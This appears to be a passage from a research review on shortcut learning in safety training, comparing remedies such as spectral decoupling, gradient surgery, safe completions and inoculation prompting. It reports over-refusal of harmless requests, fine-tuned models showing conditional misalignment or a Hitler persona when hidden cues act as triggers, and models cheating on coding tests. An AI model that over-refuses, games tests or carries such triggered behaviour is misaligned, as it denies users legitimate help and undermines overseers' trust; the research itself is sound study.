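One model needed only 100 examples to recover over 90% of its lost accuracy on tests with misleading word overlap or negation. Misspelled words remained a problem even with further training. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but performance on the original data fell substantially. The model had probably not learned arithmetic, since three simple rules got over 80% of that test right. Fast recovery can therefore mean that the model has found another shortcut.

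For safety training, the added examples should include both harmless requests in alarming words and harmful ones in mild words. With only the harmless ones, the model could improve by refusing less often in general. Fast learning from a balanced set would suggest that the model already had the intended feature, which would count against a complete failure to learn it. It wouldn't distinguish underspecification from a connection that starvation had left weak, because conflicting examples fix both. A more useful test is to compare the model with a copy trained without the cue. If the model trained with the cue needs many more conflicting examples to reach the same performance, the cue did lasting damage.

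### Which tests have safety studies run?

Published work on safety training has concentrated on the tests that need no second training run.

| Test | Closest published work |
|---|---|
| Harmless requests with the cue | Common, for example in XSTest, OR-Bench and the study by Xue and colleagues |
| Harmful requests without the cue | *Safety Mirage* hid the opening word; most studies leave this combination out |
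| Training with the cue removed | Kim and Kim removed stock refusals from the answers, but none of the studies removed a cue from the prompts and kept everything else |
| Cue kept, gradient prevented from fading | None |
| Decoders before and after safety training | Llorente-Saguer and Maruyama and Pace, without varying the cue |
| Gradient for intent over time | Lu and colleagues tracked similarity between prompts, and *DeShortcut-Align* tracked the size of the loss |
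| A few conflicting examples | Xue and colleagues and *DeShortcut-Align* included them from the start of training, not afterwards |

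## Which remedies work, and at what cost?

Most remedies for proxy reliance could help with several of its possible causes, so their success rarely shows which cause was responsible. Only spectral decoupling was designed specifically to counter starvation. It is the penalty on large logits that restored the curved boundary in the two-moons problem, and *Gradient Starvation* derives it from the same theory as Theorem 2.

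### Penalising large logits

An example's margin, m, is its logit with the sign flipped for one class, so that positive always means "towards the right answer". The remaining error on the example is α = 1/(1 + e^m), which is the 1 − p of the worked example. Ordinary training with weight decay minimises

Σ log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a linearised network, the margins at the end of training satisfy

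m_i = (1/λ) × Σ_j K_ij α_j

where K_ij is the NTK similarity between examples i and j. The margin on one example therefore depends on the errors left on all the examples that resemble it, which is the coupling behind Theorem 2.

Spectral decoupling replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits:

Σ [log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (λ/2) m_i²]

Each example now has its own term, which is lowest when

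m_i = α_i/λ

The similarities cancel out because K contains the squared strength of each feature and the new penalty divides by the same squared strengths. Strengthening one feature therefore no longer changes the final response to another, which rules out starvation in the formal sense. With λ = 0.01, every margin settles at about 3.4, so the network is about 97% confident in each example and the remaining error stays at about 3% instead of shrinking towards zero.

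This works only if the network can adjust the margins separately. In the worked example it can't, because every harmful request has a proxy value of 3 and an intended value of 1. The weights keep their 3-to-1 ratio, and the penalty only makes the classifier less confident. When the features conflict, the classifier gives the right label a probability of about 6% instead of 2.5%.

The outcome changes if a few harmful requests use mild wording and have a proxy value of −3. Their margin is −3a + b and the margin on the other harmful requests is 3a + b, where a is the proxy's weight and b is the intended feature's weight. The two margins can be equal only if a is zero, so the best solution does not use the proxy, however rare the exceptions are. Training might still take a long time to reach that solution.

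Puli and colleagues attribute the success of spectral decoupling to its preference for equal margins. In their linear problem, the penalty raised test accuracy to 100%, from below 40% with ordinary training. Other losses that favour equal margins worked too. Theorem 2 can't explain these results because it assumes that training examples have little in common, and many in this problem overlap heavily. So a network that improves under the penalty wasn't necessarily suffering from gradient starvation.

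### How well does the penalty work?

Spectral decoupling, a modified loss, raised test accuracy on the coloured digits from 23.7% to 68.4%, although the network still learned the colour cue. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the settings for all the methods they compared on this task were chosen using the test condition. This matters because the training data gave no reason to prefer shape. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training examples, depending on the subset, while shape could match it in at most 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The penalty cut training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%, and without the test digits, a developer would probably have taken that drop as a sign that the penalty was too strong.

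In the hair-colour task, blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version pulled the logits towards a target value instead of zero, and the researchers tuned the target and the strength of the pull separately for each class. Group DRO reached 87.8% on the worst group, but it requires labels identifying which photographs show men.

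Part of that large gain may come from a weak baseline. Ordinary training reached 72.8% on the worst group when Puli and colleagues tuned its learning rate and weight decay. They also compared the methods with and without group labels in the validation data, since a developer often won't know what the proxy is. Just Train Twice, the third method in the table, trains one classifier and then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

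| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, groups known for tuning | 72.8% | 81.4% | 75.2% |
| Hair colour, groups unknown | 57.5% | 70.3% | 53.3% |
| Toxic comments, groups known for tuning | 60.1% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Toxic comments, groups unknown | 60.7% | 67.8% | 53.4% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and some varied by several points. Still, spectral decoupling kept most of its advantage when nobody had identified the proxy, and it took no longer than ordinary training.

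The toxic-comment task seems to be the only test of spectral decoupling on language, and it uses a classifier rather than a model that writes answers. Nobody appears to have tried the method when fine-tuning a chat model. Applying it directly would be awkward, because penalizing the logits of every token in the vocabulary would also make the model less sure of ordinary words. Penalizing the gap between the logits for starting to refuse and starting to comply might be more practical.

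*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) constrains the logits of tokens typical of refusals, but its purpose is to stop later fine-tuning from eroding a model's existing refusals, so it would preserve a proxy that the model already relied on. Young's recovery penalty supplies gradient to late tokens rather than to a neglected feature.

### Giving exceptions more weight

If the training set contains a few examples that contradict the proxy, a trainer can give them more weight. Group DRO does this using labels for the proxy, while Just Train Twice uses a first classifier's mistakes to estimate which examples matter. That estimate is good only to the extent that the first classifier follows the proxy without memorising the exceptions. The table shows how poorly the method can do when there are no group labels to check this. Just Train Twice also took two to six times as long per epoch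 as ordinary training.

Upweighting examples delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. Giving an example 100 times the weight makes its gradient 100 times larger, but under cross-entropy the gradient shrinks back to its unweighted size once the margin grows by another 4.6. Puli and colleagues note that a reweighted linear classifier eventually reaches the same max-margin solution as an ordinary one. Discarding examples from the larger groups changes the solution, but leaves less data to learn from.

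In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find useful exceptions in language-model data without naming any cue. They trained a small model briefly, recorded how its loss on each example changed, and split the examples into two clusters. They then repeated or augmented the examples in the higher-loss cluster, assuming that slowly learned examples lack the easy features. Fine-tuning four models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters on the resulting data improved maths accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 59%.

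The idea of changing the training data came from an optimiser called sharpness-aware minimisation. In a simplified transformer, this optimiser spreads learning more evenly across features, but a version for language models takes over six times as long as the standard optimiser. Changing the data takes much less compute.

Gangavarapu and colleagues didn't test the method on safety training, where it would face two problems. An example can be slow to learn because it is mislabelled, and repeating it would do harm. And if the data contain no harmful requests in mild language, the method has no suitable examples to repeat.

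### Adding examples that break the link

A trainer can also write the missing examples, which are harmless prompts that keep the cue but reverse the intent. These produced the largest reductions in over-refusal in the studies by Xue and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. The trainer doesn't need a list of cues in advance, since a language model can extract likely ones from the harmful prompts. But the fine-tuned model can start relying on a new cue, as when the template gap doubled in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

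Adding harmless data can make matters worse if only the harmful examples contain the cue, because the cue then becomes a reliable sign of when to misbehave. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish dishes, and none of the safe ones were. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard emergent-misalignment questions. When the researchers changed "bored on a road trip" to "bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

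The same happened with insecure code. Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat kept misalignment below 0.4% on the standard questions, but adding a system prompt to answer in the form of a Python string raised it to 22.3%. Training on 10,000 harmless chat examples after the insecure code worked better. Misalignment under the same system prompt was 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. A developer who doesn't know which cue the bad examples share could easily miss the remaining misalignment in either case.

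### Editing the gradient

In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove the harmful part of each update. They calculate the gradient for every training example and compare it with the gradient on a validation set in which the shortcut doesn't determine the answer. They treat an example as suspect if the two gradients point in different directions, or if most of the example's gradient comes from the final answer and little from the reasoning before it.

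Suspicious examples get less weight. The method also reduces the gradient from their answer tokens and, if an example's gradient is poorly aligned with the validation gradient, applies "gradient surgery":

g′ = g − ((g · v)/‖v‖²) v

where g is the example's gradient and v is the validation gradient. If v = (1, 0) and g = (−1, 2), the result is (0, 2), so the example no longer pushes against the validation set. But the published method applies this formula whenever the cosine similarity between g and v is below 0.3. If g = (0.2, 2), the similarity is about 0.1, and the surgery removes the 0.2 that would have helped.

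The results are nevertheless striking. Averaged over three artificial tasks, accuracy on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 19.0% |
| Group DRO | 36.0% |
| Removing examples the model is confident about | 54.6% |
| Reweighting alone | 40.1% |
| Gradient surgery alone | 40.5% |
| Reweighting and gradient surgery | 87.9% |

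Despite the paper's title, the model had only 3.2 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a small chat model. One task was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, with the size of the first number as the shortcut. The method used 500 validation examples that followed the true rule, and none of the comparison methods simply added those examples to the training set. Adding them, or refitting the last layer on them, would be a natural way to test whether the method is worth the trouble. Training took about 2.5 times as long as usual.

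The trainer needs validation data in which the shortcut fails. Collecting such data usually requires a good idea of what the shortcut is, even though the method doesn't require the trainer to name it. If a second shortcut also worked in the validation set, nothing in that data would lead the method to suppress it.

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) describes a way to edit the model after fine-tuning. The method uses singular value decomposition to split the change in the weights into components, then discards the weakest, which seem to carry more of the shortcut than of the task. On a toxic-comment dataset, this reduced the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The gains on three other datasets were smaller.

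Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did nearly the opposite when they removed the dominant direction to suppress an unintended trait. Both approaches could be right, because hidden malice that runs through every training example may produce the strongest pattern, while a cue that helps with only some comments may produce a weak one. A developer would need a test that exposes the unwanted feature to know whether to remove the strong pattern or the weak one. If the model learned only the shortcut, neither edit could recover the intended behaviour.

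### Judging the answer instead of the refusal

If the training target rewards refusal itself, a model that refuses too much has learned what its developers taught it. OpenAI changed the target with safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in 2025. The model no longer has to decide between full compliance and refusal. It learns to be as helpful as it can within the limits of a safety policy, and during reinforcement learning its reward is

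reward = helpfulness × safety

For a chemistry question that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, detailed instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal and a general explanation without the dangerous details might both score 1 for safety, but the refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and the explanation 0.7. The explanation therefore earns the highest reward, and the model can give it without guessing the user's intent from the wording. OpenAI reported that the method made its models more helpful and safer, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

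This target should also saturate more slowly. Under a refuse-or-comply rule, eight refusals of the same prompt would all earn the full reward, so GRPO would have no gradient. If some refusals offer a useful alternative and others don't, the new reward still gives them different scores. An improvement from safe completions therefore can't show whether the old problem was a bad target, saturation or both.

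The trainer doesn't need to know the cue in the prompts, but the graders can introduce new cues. A safety grader that treats refusal wording as a sign of harmlessness, as many guard models do, would reward harmful answers that contain an apology. A helpfulness grader that scores jargon highly would similarly reward answers for their style.

In 2024, OpenAI trained models to reason over a written policy, a method it called deliberative alignment. A model first writes reasoning and answers with the relevant policy in its prompt. A grader selects the good ones, and OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on these with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall the rules. Reinforcement learning follows, using a grader that is given the policy. OpenAI reported that the models refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

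Later work, including Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with ethical advice, supports the general idea. But reasoning doesn't help much if the reward doesn't depend on it. Liu and colleagues' plain GRPO models reasoned before answering, yet they refused most harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Policy reasoning also requires a policy that covers the case, and it makes every answer take longer to produce. A model can also learn to apply its principles only in certain settings, as when Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name.

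### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed training answers but changes the training prompts to ask for the flaw. The developer then removes that request when using the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", it afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals.

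The method also reduces emergent misalignment. When every training prompt included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on insecure code still learned to write it but rarely misbehaved on other tasks. An irrelevant instruction did not have this effect, nor did one that mentioned writing code but not the errors in it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an ordinary proxy in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to rate restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance always went with high ratings, as in the experiment described earlier, then tested it on reviews with the pattern reversed. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher sentiment recovered most of the accuracy lost to the proxy. Naming the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, worked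 much less well.

The developer therefore needs to know the cue, or at least the unwanted behaviour, and describe it well. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with a correlation of 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and 0.57 to 0.69 in three other settings. Small changes in wording could still matter. In a test of whether models agree with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

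Inoculation can turn the instruction itself into a new cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the formatting of those 90 examples. Inoculation usually reduced this rate to nearly zero, but restoring the instruction raised it to nearly 100%. In some training runs, "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the Hitler persona. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the outcome is hard to predict.

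*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested an invented token meant to confine the bad behaviour, but three other prompts without the token all increased misalignment. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes a further stage that teaches the model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is present. This targets the inoculation prompt directly, but nobody can list every other phrase that might have the same effect.

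Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning in their experiments, and inoculation may be safer in reinforcement learning. They cite a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a realistic reinforcement learning setup, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude. Those tests didn't restore the training instruction, so they don't rule out that the instruction could still trigger misalignment.

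### Is inoculation deliberate starvation?

Tan and colleagues' explanation closely resembles gradient starvation. An instruction to speak Spanish makes a Spanish answer less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on its general behaviour to change. If the instruction raises the probability p of a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, the factor 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05, and the push towards Spanish becomes about a twentieth as strong.

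Dubiński and colleagues found some support for this. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions incorrectly, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the training answers, restoring the instruction triggered misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself under the same instruction, which made them less surprising to it. In two other models, misalignment under such triggers also tended to rise as the training answers became less probable.

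But a weaker gradient can't be the whole explanation. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, none of the instructions made the Qwen 2 model cheat on coding tests before fine-tuning, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned from fine-tuning. In the Hitler experiment, the inoculated models learned the persona more strongly than the ordinary models did, but tied it to the instruction. If the gradient had vanished, they should have learned little about the persona.

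In inoculation, the trainer deliberately uses one cue to crowd out a broader lesson, and starvation may be part of how this works. The instruction is like the red arrows in the chess book, except that the trainer wants the model to depend on it and plans to remove it later. Nobody has measured the gradient for the broader trait with and without the instruction, which would show how much of the effect comes from starvation.
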